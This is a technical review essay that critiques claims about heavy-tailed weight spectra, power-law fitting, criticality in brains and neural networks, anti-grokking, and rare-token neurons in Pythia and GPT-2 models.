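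The correlations within single families are less reliable than they look. The DenseNet family has only four models, which chance alone would rank perfectly in the expected direction one time in 24. The pooled figures mix architectures, so they are open to Simpson's paradox. Still, the sign of α's correlation varies between families, which is hard to reconcile with using α as a general measure of quality.

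Wilson and colleagues instead propose the free energy in the last row as a measure. With their preferred regularisation, it depends only on the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the final layer's eigenvalues to their geometric mean. Four equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 1, and eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1 and 0.25 give about 1.56. In current models a lower ratio goes with higher accuracy, so by this measure an even spectrum is better.

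That is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavier tails are better. Wilson and colleagues prove that the free energy falls as κ rises, once the ratio of κ to the rate of the exponential cut-off is at its best value. They describe a larger κ as a heavier tail, which is correct if the cut-off stays fixed. But their result holds the mean eigenvalue fixed, and a larger κ then moves the spectrum closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law.

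The new measure failed for vision transformers and for models with dropout before the final layer. For language models, the correlation was −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models, both short of the magnitude of about 0.89 needed for conventional statistical significance with six models. The correlations during training were much higher, but two quantities that both fall steadily during a run will correlate whether or not they are connected. For image classifiers, Wilson and colleagues also had to set the regularisation using the epoch with the lowest test error.

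Other researchers still use the exponent. *HTMuon* (2026) bases a training algorithm on the association between heavier tails and better models. Such an intervention could test that association more strongly than a survey if it changed the exponent and little else.

### Anti-grokking

Very long training runs give some support to the claim that α should not fall below 2. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) followed a small digit classifier for ten million steps. After about 100,000 steps, the network fitted its training data but generalised poorly. Its test accuracy peaked at about a million steps, then collapsed while training accuracy stayed high, which the paper calls anti-grokking. During the collapse, α was below 2.

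The researchers also counted "correlation traps", which are eigenvalues that lie beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge after the entries of a weight matrix are shuffled. Shuffling changes only the positions of the entries, so such an outlier must come from their values, for instance from a few very large ones. In the run without weight decay, the first layer had on average 7.5 traps after the collapse, with a wide spread of 5.6. The researchers write that no traps appeared before anti-grokking, but their table lists one in each layer at peak accuracy, so a single trap is not a reliable warning of collapse.

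Follow-up work strengthens the evidence for this association. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports an average of about four traps during anti-grokking and almost none earlier. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) found the same pattern in a transformer trained on modular addition. Before grokking, the transformer also had high training accuracy and poor test accuracy, but few or no traps, so traps do not simply indicate a gap between training and test accuracy. The paper does not claim that all overfitting produces traps. It also counts traps in OpenAI's gpt-oss language models, but suggests only that they may help to diagnose harmful overfitting in those models.

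These results support a narrower claim than the surveys did, namely that certain outliers and very small exponents accompany a late collapse in a few small networks. They are not fully independent of the theory's originators, since they use Martin's WeightWatcher software. Wilson and colleagues are not independent either, since Mahoney is one of them, but this makes their negative result for α more telling.

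### From layers to units

According to *Distributed Specialization* (2025), researchers often interpret exponents below 2 as signs of functional specialisation. The eigenvalues alone cannot justify this interpretation, because they can stay the same when specialised units turn into mixtures of one another, as the quadratic matrix can in Barbier and colleagues' wide networks.

If a layer has 1,000 units, each of which responds only to its own pattern, and their squared weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, then the number of eigenvalues above λ is about 1/λ. This gives an α of 2, the value that *SETOL* treats as ideal. A random rotation turns every unit into a mixture of all 1,000 patterns but leaves α unchanged.

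Specialisation can make a spectrum more uniform. On the plateau of Saad and Solla's two-unit student, all the overlaps Q are 1/3, so the matrix Q has eigenvalues 2/3 and 0. Once each unit has aligned with its own teacher unit, both eigenvalues are 1.

The eigenvectors contain some of the missing information. If the eigenvector of a large eigenvalue is concentrated on a few units, those units account for the outlier. Martin and Mahoney found that the eigenvectors of the largest eigenvalues tended to be more concentrated than the rest, especially under strong regularisation. Such concentration can identify units with unusual weights, but not what those units respond to. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* also plotted the incoming weights of first-layer units as images. During anti-grokking, some of them looked like digits, which the paper interprets as memorisation. This method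 works in the first layer because the inputs are pixels. In deeper layers the inputs are other units, so the weights can be interpreted only if someone already knows what those units do.

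## What a power law can show about its cause

Claims that a network is critical often rest on two inferences. Researchers infer a power law from measurements that fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, then infer from the power law that the network is near a critical point. The first inference is statistical, and twenty data points are rarely enough to establish it. The second is usually weaker, because many processes produce power laws without a critical point.

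### From a straight line to a power law

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a procedure that many fields have since adopted. Real data usually follow a power law only above some cut-off, x_min. If k values lie above it, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the density exponent is

α̂ = 1 + k/Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

This works because the logarithm of x/x_min averages 1/(α − 1) under a power law. If the logarithms average 0.5, for example, α̂ is 3. Statisticians call the formula for α̂ the Hill estimator.

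The standard error is about (α̂ − 1)/√k, so the relative error of the tail index, α − 1, is about 1/√k, or 10% for 100 values and 22% for 20. With 20 values and an α̂ of 3, the true α could plausibly lie between 2.1 and 3.9. The formula assumes independent observations, but the eigenvalues of a weight matrix generally repel one another.

The estimate depends heavily on the cut-off when the data do not follow a power law. For example, if x is lognormal, so that its logarithm is Gaussian, and that logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the Hill estimator applied to a very large sample gives an α of 1.63 for the top half of the values, 1.95 for the top 16%, 2.34 for the top 2.3% and 2.77 for the top 0.13%. A researcher who chose the cut-off by eye could report any of these values.

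Clauset and colleagues instead choose the cut-off that minimises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted power law. In their tests, this worked well with about 1,000 or more values above the cut-off, but many layers have fewer eigenvalues than that in their tails.

A fitting procedure returns an exponent for any data, so the next step is a goodness-of-fit test. The researcher generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each one and measures how far the dataset is from that fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial datasets that fit worse than the real one. A small p-value counts against the power law, and Clauset and colleagues reject it at 0.1 or below. With 100 values, the test could not reject a power law even for data from a lognormal or exponential distribution.

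The last step compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. It calculates which distribution makes the data more probable and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed the goodness-of-fit test. The comparison ruled out a lognormal for only one dataset, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law had already failed there. The one case they call truly convincing is the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, but the comparison with a lognormal was inconclusive there too, with a p-value of 0.69.

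Instead of taking these steps, many papers sort the values from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to the logarithms of value and rank. A high R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is weak evidence of a power law, because sorting guarantees a steadily falling curve and many such curves are nearly straight over a limited range. For the top 16% of a large lognormal sample, R² is about 0.98, whatever the lognormal's width.

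The error bars from such a regression are also misleading, because neighbouring points on a rank plot share most of their data. Clauset and colleagues fitted a rank plot of 10,000 simulated whole numbers with a true α of 2.5. The regression gave 2.570 with a stated error of 0.006, which is almost twelve standard errors too high. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that straight-line fits on logarithmic axes can be grossly wrong and recommends maximum likelihood.

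### Three exponents for the same distribution

If a density has exponent α, its rank plot has exponent 1/(α − 1). The rank of a value x is the number of values at least as large as x, which is proportional to x to the power −(α − 1), so the value at rank r is proportional to r to the power −1/(α − 1). Zipf's law, in which frequency is inversely proportional to rank, has a rank exponent of 1 and a density exponent of 2.

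| Reported quantity | Value for Zipf's law | Infinite mean | Infinite variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density exponent, α | 2 | 2 or below | 3 or below |
| Tail index, α − 1 | 1 | 1 or below | 2 or below |
| Rank exponent, 1/(α − 1) | 1 | 1 or above | 1/2 or above |

Authors use the letter α for all three. Clauset and colleagues use it for the density exponent, while *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2013) uses it for the rank exponent. *Robust Near-Critical Dynamics in Heavy-Tailed Neural Networks* (Kojima, 2026) uses it for the stability index, which equals the tail index when it is below 2. At exactly 2, the distribution is Gaussian and has no power-law tail.

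A threshold of 2 therefore means different things in different papers. *SETOL* places its limit at a density exponent of 2. If a program reports a tail index of 1.8 for a layer, anyone who mistakes this for a density exponent will conclude that the layer has passed the limit, although its density exponent is 2.8. Even a density exponent of 1.8 would be weak evidence that the layer had passed the limit if it were estimated from 20 eigenvalues, because its standard error would be about 0.18.

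### Why power laws suggest criticality

A magnet reaches its critical point only if someone sets the temperature correctly. In 1987, Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach a critical state without such tuning, and called this self-organised criticality. Their example was a simulated sandpile on a grid. Grains land one at a time on random squares. A square that holds four grains topples and gives one to each neighbouring square, which may topple in turn and start an avalanche. Grains that fall off the edge of the grid leave the simulation.

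If the pile is too flat, most avalanches are small and sand accumulates. If it is too steep, large avalanches carry sand off the edge. The pile therefore settles into a state in between, where avalanches of all sizes occur and their sizes follow a power law, up to a limit set by the size of the grid.

A branching process is the simplest model of a chain reaction of this kind. Let b be the average number of further events that each event triggers. If b is below 1, the average avalanche contains 1/(1 − b) events, which is 10 for b = 0.9 and 100 for b = 0.99. At b = 1 there is no typical size, and avalanche sizes follow a power law with a density exponent of 3/2. To show that training is self-organised in this sense, researchers would need to find a feedback that returns b to 1 whether it has risen above or fallen below that value.

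Mora and Bialek, in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010), argued that Zipf's law is itself a signature of criticality in a precise sense. If a state's energy is defined as E = −ln P, where P is its probability, then rare states have high energy. Under Zipf's law, the number of states with energy up to E grows as e^E, while the probability of each falls as e^(−E). The two effects cancel, so every energy within the available range is equally likely.

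A flat distribution over a wide range of energies is unusual for a large system. In a gas, for example, the total energy varies by only a tiny fraction of its average. Heat capacity measures how much the energy fluctuates, so the flat distribution corresponds to a diverging heat capacity, which is a standard sign of a critical point.

### Power laws without a critical point

Schwab and colleagues showed that a hidden variable can produce the same flat distribution even if the parts of the system do not interact. In a special case of their model, 100 neurons fire independently, each with probability q, and q changes with a stimulus that the experimenter does not record. Let q be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Averaged over q, the probability of a particular pattern with K active neurons is

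P = 1/[101 × C(100, K)]

where C(100, K) is the number of patterns with K active neurons. Common types of pattern are few and rare types are many, in exactly inverse proportion.

The two most common patterns, no neurons active and all neurons active, each have a probability of 1/101. The next 200, with one neuron active or one silent, each have a probability of 1/10,100. The next 9,900 each have a probability of about 1/500,000. At the end of each group, the rank multiplied by the probability is about 0.02, so the steps follow Zipf's law. They do so even though nobody tuned the neurons to a critical point and the neurons do not affect each other.

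The result does not depend on these simplifications. Schwab and colleagues simulated 200 neurons that responded differently to the hidden variable and found a rank exponent of 1.012. With random interactions between the neurons, the exponent was 1.011. For 100 identical neurons, Zipf's law held as the width of the hidden variable's distribution varied a hundredfold, but it failed when the distribution was too narrow.

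Schwab and colleagues also analysed recordings from a blowfly neuron that responds to motion. Its firing patterns over 40 milliseconds were close to Zipf's law. A simulated neuron given the same stimulus, with random firing and a short recovery period after each spike, also followed Zipf's law. By Mora and Bialek's definition such data are still critical, because the energies are spread evenly. But the spread comes from the stimulus, so it reveals little about interactions within the network. Schwab and colleagues propose testing for this by varying the range of the stimulus. If the stimulus causes the power law, narrowing its range should make the law disappear.

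*Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) extended this argument and applied it to language. Language has a few common determiners, such as "the", and many nouns, most of them rare. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law when all parts of speech are combined, but not within a single part of speech. Differences between parts of speech account for 58% of the variance in word energy, so the mixture explains much, but not all, of the law. A mixture can fail to produce the law if it leaves gaps in the range of energies, or if every component of the data has its own independent hidden variable.

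Mixtures can produce other exponents. Suppose each unit's activity follows an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, and the rates λ differ between units with a density proportional to λ^(m−1) near zero. The pooled activities then have a power-law tail with a density exponent of m + 1. If the density of rates is constant near zero, m is 1 and the exponent is 2. Analysing each unit separately would show that the power law comes from pooling units with different rates.

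Multiplicative growth can also produce a power law. According to Aitchison and colleagues, it is the widely accepted explanation for city sizes. If a city's population changes by a random percentage each year, its logarithm takes random steps, and after many years the populations follow a lognormal distribution. Adding a minimum size turns this into a power law. Suppose a city doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, but can't shrink below 1,000 people. In the long run, cities become half as common with each doubling of size, so the tail index is 1, as in Zipf's law. This process differs from one that gives a lognormal only in having a minimum, so it is unsurprising that Clauset and colleagues could rarely tell the two distributions apart.

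A power law in a learner's outputs can also come from its data. A language model that ignores context minimises its error by assigning each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text. Its output probabilities then follow Zipf's law because the word frequencies do.

Weights can also inherit a power law from the data. Suppose a linear layer starts with zero weights and has to learn a rotation of its inputs, whose variances along perpendicular directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first gradient step changes the weights along each direction in proportion to its variance, so the eigenvalues in the weight spectrum are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their rank exponent is 2, which gives an α of 1.5. Once the layer has learned the rotation perfectly, all the eigenvalues are equal and there is no power law. The heavy tail in this example therefore comes from the data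 and from stopping training early.

*On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013) derives Zipf's law as the most informative distribution for a given entropy, and suggests that the law can arise when researchers choose to measure the variables that reveal the widest range of behaviour.

### The debate over criticality in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued about these inferences for two decades. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported that the sizes of bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex, which they called neuronal avalanches, followed a power law with an exponent close to 3/2. This matches the exponent for a branching process at b = 1 and encouraged the hypothesis that the brain operates near a critical point, where it would respond to the widest range of signals. Critics replied that a single exponent was weak evidence because other processes could easily produce it.

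Defenders of the hypothesis now regard relations between exponents as stronger evidence. Let avalanche sizes have the density exponent τ and durations the density exponent τ′, and let the average size of an avalanche grow as its duration to the power γ. A critical system should satisfy

γ = (τ′ − 1)/(τ − 1)

For the branching process, τ is 3/2, τ′ is 2 and γ is 2, and these values satisfy the equation. Three separately measured exponents are less likely to satisfy it by chance than one exponent is to fall near 3/2.

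Satisfying the relation still does not prove criticality. If duration largely determines size, the share of avalanches lasting longer than T equals the share larger than about T^γ. The relation then follows from the two power laws by algebra, whatever produced them. An experiment that changes a control parameter, such as the balance between excitation and inhibition, is more informative. Avalanches should have a typical size on one side of the critical value, keep growing on the other, and follow a power law only near the critical value.

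Kojima's model shows why finding heavy-tailed connections cannot replace such an experiment. In this recurrent network, connection strengths follow a Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1, and a unit fires when its filtered input exceeds a threshold θ. Activity appears in a continuous transition when the coupling strength g reaches πθ. The tail index is the same at every value of g, so it does not show whether the network is near the transition.

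Heavy tails make it easier to be near the critical point in this model. Near the transition, a network's sensitivity to weak inputs grows as the inverse square root of the distance from it, 1/√(g − πθ), whereas in standard theories with Gaussian connections it grows as the inverse of the distance. Moving a hundred times closer to the transition therefore raises the sensitivity tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Kojima interprets this slower growth as a broader near-critical region, which would need less precise tuning. But the model assumes heavy tails rather than deriving them from criticality, and it does not include learning.

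### Claims about artificial networks

*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* makes the most detailed recent claim that training drives artificial networks to criticality. The researchers trained three-layer networks to classify handwritten digits, then pruned each network, for each digit, to a small group of neurons that could still recognise it. Across all digits and training settings, the sizes of these groups followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, which the paper identifies with the 3/2 law of neuronal avalanches.

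The statistical evidence for this power law is weak. The main text reports fitted exponents but no goodness-of-fit test or comparison with a lognormal distribution, and the researchers are withholding detailed methods until formal publication. The networks had between 30 and 1,010 neurons, which limited the range of possible group sizes.

Pooling networks of different sizes is a more serious problem. The paper reports that larger networks have larger groups, so the pooled distribution depends on which network sizes the researchers trained. If group size were proportional to network size, and the researchers had spaced the network sizes evenly on a logarithmic axis, the pooled density would have an exponent of 1 without any criticality. It would be more useful to compare group sizes within networks of one size.

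The analogy with avalanches is also loose. A neuronal avalanche is an event that spreads through a network over time, whereas the groups in this paper are fixed sets of neurons left after pruning. The groups have no duration, so nobody can test the relation between size and duration exponents on them.

The paper also reports power laws for the strengths of connections and for the number of other neurons whose activity strongly correlates with each neuron's. To explain the connection strengths, the researchers simulated a process that redistributes some weight at random and uses the rest to reinforce connections between correlated neurons. The simulation produced power laws over a range of settings, with exponent α = 1 + 0.6/P, where P is a probability in the model. At P = 0.37, the value that matched the trained network, α is about 2.6, and at P = 0.6 it would be 2. Because power laws appear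 throughout this range rather than only at one critical value, the simulation supports reinforcement as their cause better than it supports criticality.

Some AI alignment researchers have extended the critical brain hypothesis to language models. They point out that a short prompt or a little extra training can greatly change a model's behaviour, and that grokking resembles the slow response of physical systems near a critical point. These similarities are suggestive, but systems far from any phase transition are often highly sensitive too. For example, a steep decision boundary is enough for a small change in input to produce a large change in output.

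One test of the hypothesis is whether the sizes of bursts of large activations that spread through a model's layers follow a power law with an exponent near 1.5 just before a new ability appears. That result alone would be weak evidence, because prompts vary in length, topic and difficulty, and any of these could act as a hidden variable. The evidence would be stronger if the power law persisted when prompts were closely matched, appeared only near the change in ability, and came with the predicted relation between burst sizes and durations.

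Another proposed test is whether models are much easier to align by further training during such a period than after it. A positive result would be useful to developers whatever its cause, but it would not establish criticality. The weights of a partly trained network have not settled, and that alone may be enough to make it easier to change.

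## Rare-token neurons, a direct test in language models

In three papers from 2025, researchers applied these ideas to individual neurons in language models. They searched for neurons that strongly affect the prediction of rare tokens, and linked them to power laws, heavy-tailed weights and a second-order phase transition. Their ablation experiments are reasonable evidence that a few neurons affect rare tokens unusually strongly. The evidence for a phase transition is very weak. Other researchers had already described neurons that regulate a model's confidence, and these may account for much of the pattern.

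### Ranking neurons by ablation

All three papers study the last MLP layer of models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is the part of a transformer that processes each position in the text separately. Each of its neurons multiplies its activation n by a fixed vector of output weights w and adds the result to the model's internal state x. Mean ablation replaces n with its average n̄, which changes the state to

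x + (n̄ − n)w

After the last MLP layer, LayerNorm rescales the state to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix converts it into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

The researchers defined a neuron's influence as the average absolute change in loss when they ablated it, so a neuron can have high influence without helping the model. Suppose ablating a neuron lowers the probability of one correct token from 2% to 1.8% and raises that of another from 2% to 2.2%. The losses change by +0.105 and −0.095, so the neuron's influence is 0.1, although its net effect is almost zero.

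Liu and colleagues used 25,088 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and restricted the analysis to correctly spelled English words in the less frequent half of the distribution. They ranked the neurons by influence and plotted the ranking on logarithmic axes. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters and 4,096 neurons in this layer, the curve had three parts. The top 1.7% of neurons formed what they call a plateau, roughly the next 10% followed a power law, and the influence of the remaining 87.4% fell faster.

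Despite its name, the plateau has a slope similar to that of the power-law part, but its neurons lie above the line that extends the power law towards the top ranks. This excess was absent early in training. It appeared first in about the top four neurons and later spread to about twenty.

*Distributed Specialization*, by the same three researchers, extends the analysis to larger models and to common tokens. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) makes a similar comparison in Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL. Both papers report a plateau for rare tokens and none for common ones. They differ in other respects, including modularity, a measure of how strongly neurons divide into subgroups with related activity.

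| | Liu and colleagues | *Distributed Specialization* | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Below the 50th percentile of frequency, English words only | Below the 15th percentile, without the very rarest | Below the 50th percentile in the main text, under 100 occurrences in the appendix |
| Plateau | 1.7% of neurons in one graph, about 20 neurons in another | About 1% of neurons | 15 to 20 neurons |
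| Modularity of plateau neurons | Not reported | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Modularity of random neurons | Not reported | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.09 |

A token at the 30th percentile is rare in the earliest paper and common in *Distributed Specialization*. The researchers report similar results for several percentile thresholds, but they excluded the very rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently. The size of the plateau varies more between analyses. In Pythia-410M, 1.7% is about 70 neurons, more than three times the 20 in the other graph. In GPT-2 XL, 1% is 64 neurons, compared with Liu's 15 to 20. If the plateau neurons were a clearly separate population, different analyses should find its boundary in roughly the same place.

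### The claimed second-order transition

Liu and colleagues suggest that a phase transition separates the power-law part of the curve from the rapid decay. The slope is continuous where the two parts meet, but its rate of change appears to jump. This resembles a second-order transition, in which the first derivative of the free energy is continuous and the second derivative jumps.

The analogy substitutes log influence, which is measured by ablation, for the free energy and log rank for the control parameter, but neither substitute is the quantity it replaces.

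Rank is not even independent of influence, because it comes from sorting the neurons by influence. For any neuron, let p be the share of neurons with greater influence, and let f be the density of log influence at that neuron's value. The slope of the curve at that point is

−p/f

The slope therefore contains no information beyond a histogram of the influences. A jump in the slope's rate of change corresponds to a kink in the histogram. Such a kink could mean that the layer contains two types of neuron, but it does not show how the network reached that state.

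The kink is also hard to locate. Liu and colleagues estimated each slope from two neurons whose ranks differ by a factor of about 2.7, which blurs any sharp feature. Their percentages imply a boundary at about rank 520 in Pythia-410M, but they say the slope drops suddenly at a log rank of about 5, or about rank 148.

Liu and colleagues compared models of several sizes but did not measure whether the kink sharpens with size, as it should at a phase transition. *Distributed Specialization* drops the claim of a phase transition, describes the three parts as regimes, and reports that specialisation emerges gradually during training. This description also fits the earlier results better, since the excess at the top of the ranking grew step by step.

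### Three slopes from one smooth distribution

None of the three papers compares its curve with a smooth distribution that has no regimes. The calculation below, which does not come from a published source, makes this comparison. It assumes that influence is lognormal, so its logarithm is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. This is a natural starting point if influence is roughly a product of several varying factors, such as the variability of a neuron's activation and the length of its output weights.

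For a neuron z standard deviations above the mean, p/f equals σ times the Mills ratio, which is the Gaussian probability of exceeding z divided by the Gaussian density at z. With 4,096 neurons, the slope changes as follows.

| Approximate rank | z | Slope on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | −0.30σ |
| 93 | 2 | −0.42σ |
| 650 | 1 | −0.66σ |
| 2,048 | 0 | −1.25σ |
| 3,450 | −1 | −3.5σ |

The curve is shallow and nearly straight at the top, steeper in the middle and very steep at the end. The logarithmic axis makes the final fall look more sudden because it compresses the least influential 87.4% of neurons into the last quarter of the axis. A researcher could easily divide this curve into three regimes, even though every neuron comes from the same distribution and no transition has occurred.

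The lognormal does not reproduce all of Liu and colleagues' findings. Its curve bends downwards throughout, so the top neurons lie below any line fitted through the middle. If the line passes through ranks 70 and 516, the neuron at rank 10 lies about 0.24σ below it, whereas the real plateau neurons lie above their line. Chance would rarely put twenty neurons above the line at once. A lognormal is also unlikely to produce a sharp bend at rank 148, where its slope is still only −0.46σ.

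A smooth distribution can therefore explain why the curve seems to have three slopes, but not the excess at the top. The simplest way to produce the excess is to add a small group of unusually influential neurons to an otherwise smooth population. Such a group would be evidence that these neurons are special, but not that a phase transition occurred.

### The contrast with common tokens

Common tokens show no plateau, which is the researchers' best reply to the charge that the plateau is a statistical artefact. If sorting and logarithmic axes had created it, they should have created one for common tokens too. This is a good reply to the lognormal comparison and makes the excess harder to dismiss.

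The contrast is not entirely clear-cut. *Distributed Specialization* and Liu both describe the common-token curve as a power law, but a conference abstract also titled *Distributed Specialization* reports a rapid-decay regime for common tokens as well.

Liu fitted the common-token curve with a line of slope −1.84 and an R² of 0.94, and found that 95% of neurons were within 0.1 of it on the logarithmic scale. If the fit covers the whole layer, it favours a power law, because a lognormal would give an R² of only about 0.82. But in that case the other 5% of neurons must typically miss the line by a factor of six or more. That 5% is 320 neurons in GPT-2 XL, far more than the plateau contains, and Liu does not report where they rank.

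The rare-token measurements may also be noisier. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens follows Zipf's law, the rarest 15% of its entries make up about 1.4% of running text, or roughly 350 tokens in a sample of 25,088. The papers do not make clear whether the researchers counted the sample before or after filtering. If they filtered afterwards, a few rare tokens with very large changes in loss could lift several neurons above the line.

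The plateau neurons may respond to surprise or uncertainty rather than to rarity. Language models usually give rare tokens a low probability, so a neuron that mainly affects improbable tokens would seem to specialise in rare ones.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already described two types of neuron in the last MLP layer that could have this effect. The paper used the ablation measure that Liu and colleagues later adopted.

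Entropy neurons change how evenly a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, with little effect on which token it ranks first. They have unusually long output weight vectors, but write to directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional internal state. Writing to them makes the state longer, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else.

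For example, suppose the rest of the state has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 5 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 11.2, so LayerNorm shrinks the logits to 89% of their previous size. If the top token's logit was 3 above that of the only other candidate, the gap narrows to 2.7 and the top token's probability falls from 95.3% to 93.6%, but the order of the tokens does not change.

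To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons twice, once letting LayerNorm's scale adjust and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of ablating six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so the account is incomplete for one of the two model families that Liu and colleagues studied.

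One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is active when text repeats. Induction heads then make the model very confident about the next token, and the neuron reduces that confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues held the neuron at its usual level, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads greatly reduced the neuron's activity. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

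Token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They move the model's predictions towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text, which are a sensible default when the context gives little information. Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons in Pythia-410M by ablating each neuron while keeping the logits fixed along the frequency direction. For token-frequency neurons, keeping the logits fixed in this way removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect.

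One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet it moves the model's predictions closer to the true token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that without this neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron affects rare tokens as a class, and its mechanism is at least partly known.

Both types should have more influence on rare tokens than on common ones. If an entropy neuron shrinks all the logits by 1%, a token 3 below the top logit gets 0.03 closer to it, but a token 12 below gets 0.12 closer. A token-frequency neuron might change each logit by 0.01 times the token's log frequency. If the model's top prediction is a word that makes up 1% of text, the gap between that word and the actual one then changes by 0.007 if the actual word is half as common, and by 0.092 if it occurs once in a million tokens.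 Neurons that adjust the whole distribution could therefore produce a plateau for rare tokens, and it might be too weak to notice for common tokens.

Liu and colleagues cite this research, but none of the three papers reports whether the plateau contains the entropy and token-frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified. This would be easy to check in Pythia-410M, because both groups studied the same layer of that model.

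Liu's appendix describes matching rare and common tokens for length, part of speech and position in the sentence, but not for the probability that the intact model gives them. A stronger comparison would match for this probability and use equal numbers of rare and common tokens. Researchers could then test whether a power law, a lognormal or a mixture of two populations fits each ranking best. If the excess disappeared after matching, the neurons would respond to improbability rather than rarity. The case for specialised rare-token neurons would be much stronger if the excess remained after matching, even with the known confidence neurons excluded.

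### Shared activity and attention

Liu and colleagues also argue that rare-token neurons work together. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between these neurons' activations, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But uncorrelated neurons can also have a high cosine similarity if their mean activations are not zero. For example, the similarity would be 0.41 if each neuron's mean were 0.83 times its standard deviation.

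Correlation subtracts each neuron's mean activation, and the correlations in the paper's appendix are very small, averaging between 0.004 and 0.052 within groups of rare-token neurons in the five models. In GPT-2 Small, neurons that boost rare tokens are no more correlated with each other than random neurons are, and in GPT-2 Large they are less correlated. The claim that rare-token neurons avoid being active at the same time as other neurons has even less support, because the correlations between rare-token neurons and other neurons lie between −0.004 and 0.006.

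*Distributed Specialization* measures effective dimension, the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in a group's activations. As a share of group size, it was 0.72 to 0.81 for plateau neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random ones. It was lower for plateau neurons in each of five models, which could be due to coordination but also to unequal variance among the neurons. Fifty independent neurons with equal variance need 48 directions, but only 43 if ten of them have ten times the variance of the others. Ablating a neuron has a larger effect when its activations vary more, so such neurons probably rank higher by influence.

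The two later papers conclude that plateau neurons are "spatially distributed" and do not form modules. A neuron's position within an MLP layer has no meaning because of permutation symmetry. The researchers actually tested whether the neurons fall into subgroups with related activity. In *Distributed Specialization*, modularity was higher for plateau neurons in all five models. The paper dismisses this because only one difference was statistically significant. But if the true differences were zero, all five would favour the plateau neurons only one time in 32. The paper's text and table also disagree about which models some of the values belong to.

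Liu's results support the conclusion better, since they show no significant difference in either model. However, Liu linked neurons by their correlations, whereas *Distributed Specialization* used mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses. The question of modules is therefore still open.

The evidence on attention is more convincing. Removing the most important attention head reduced the activity of Liu's plateau neurons by about 8%, compared with about 7% for a random head and 42% to 45% for all the heads in a layer. The plateau neurons do not seem to depend on one dedicated head, but several heads could share the task and compensate for one another's removal. Both papers also report that attention patterns for rare and common tokens are very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Because their figures are identical, they probably come from the same measurements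 and should count as one piece of evidence.

### The weight spectra of fifty neurons

Liu and colleagues use weight spectra to link rare-token neurons to heavy-tailed self-regularisation. They took the 50 neurons that most strongly boosted rare tokens and the 50 that most strongly suppressed them. For each group, they calculated the inner products between the neurons' weight vectors and applied the Hill estimator to the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Across five models, the exponents were 1.57 to 4.30 for the rare-token groups and 6.37 to 9.33 for random groups. They interpret the lower values as a sign that rare-token neurons operate closer to criticality.

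The difference has the same direction in every model, so it is probably real. But a group of 50 neurons has only 50 eigenvalues, and the estimator uses only those in the tail. With 25 in the tail, the standard error is about 20% of the exponent, and 25 values are too few to establish a power law.

The formula in the paper also gives the tail index, which is one less than the density exponent, so the lowest value, 1.57, corresponds to a density exponent of 2.57. If the researchers used the formula as printed, none of their groups has a density exponent below 2, the value often taken as a sign of specialisation.

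The high exponents of the random groups do not describe power laws either. For 50 independent Gaussian weight vectors with 1,024 components each, as in a newly initialised Pythia-410M, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a narrow spectrum with no tail. The formula gives an exponent of about 4 for that spectrum if the cut-off is at the peak, and about 11 if only the top quarter of eigenvalues is used. Liu and colleagues set the cut-off at the peak, and their rare-token groups in Pythia-410M have exponents of 3.43 and 3.80, about the same as pure noise.

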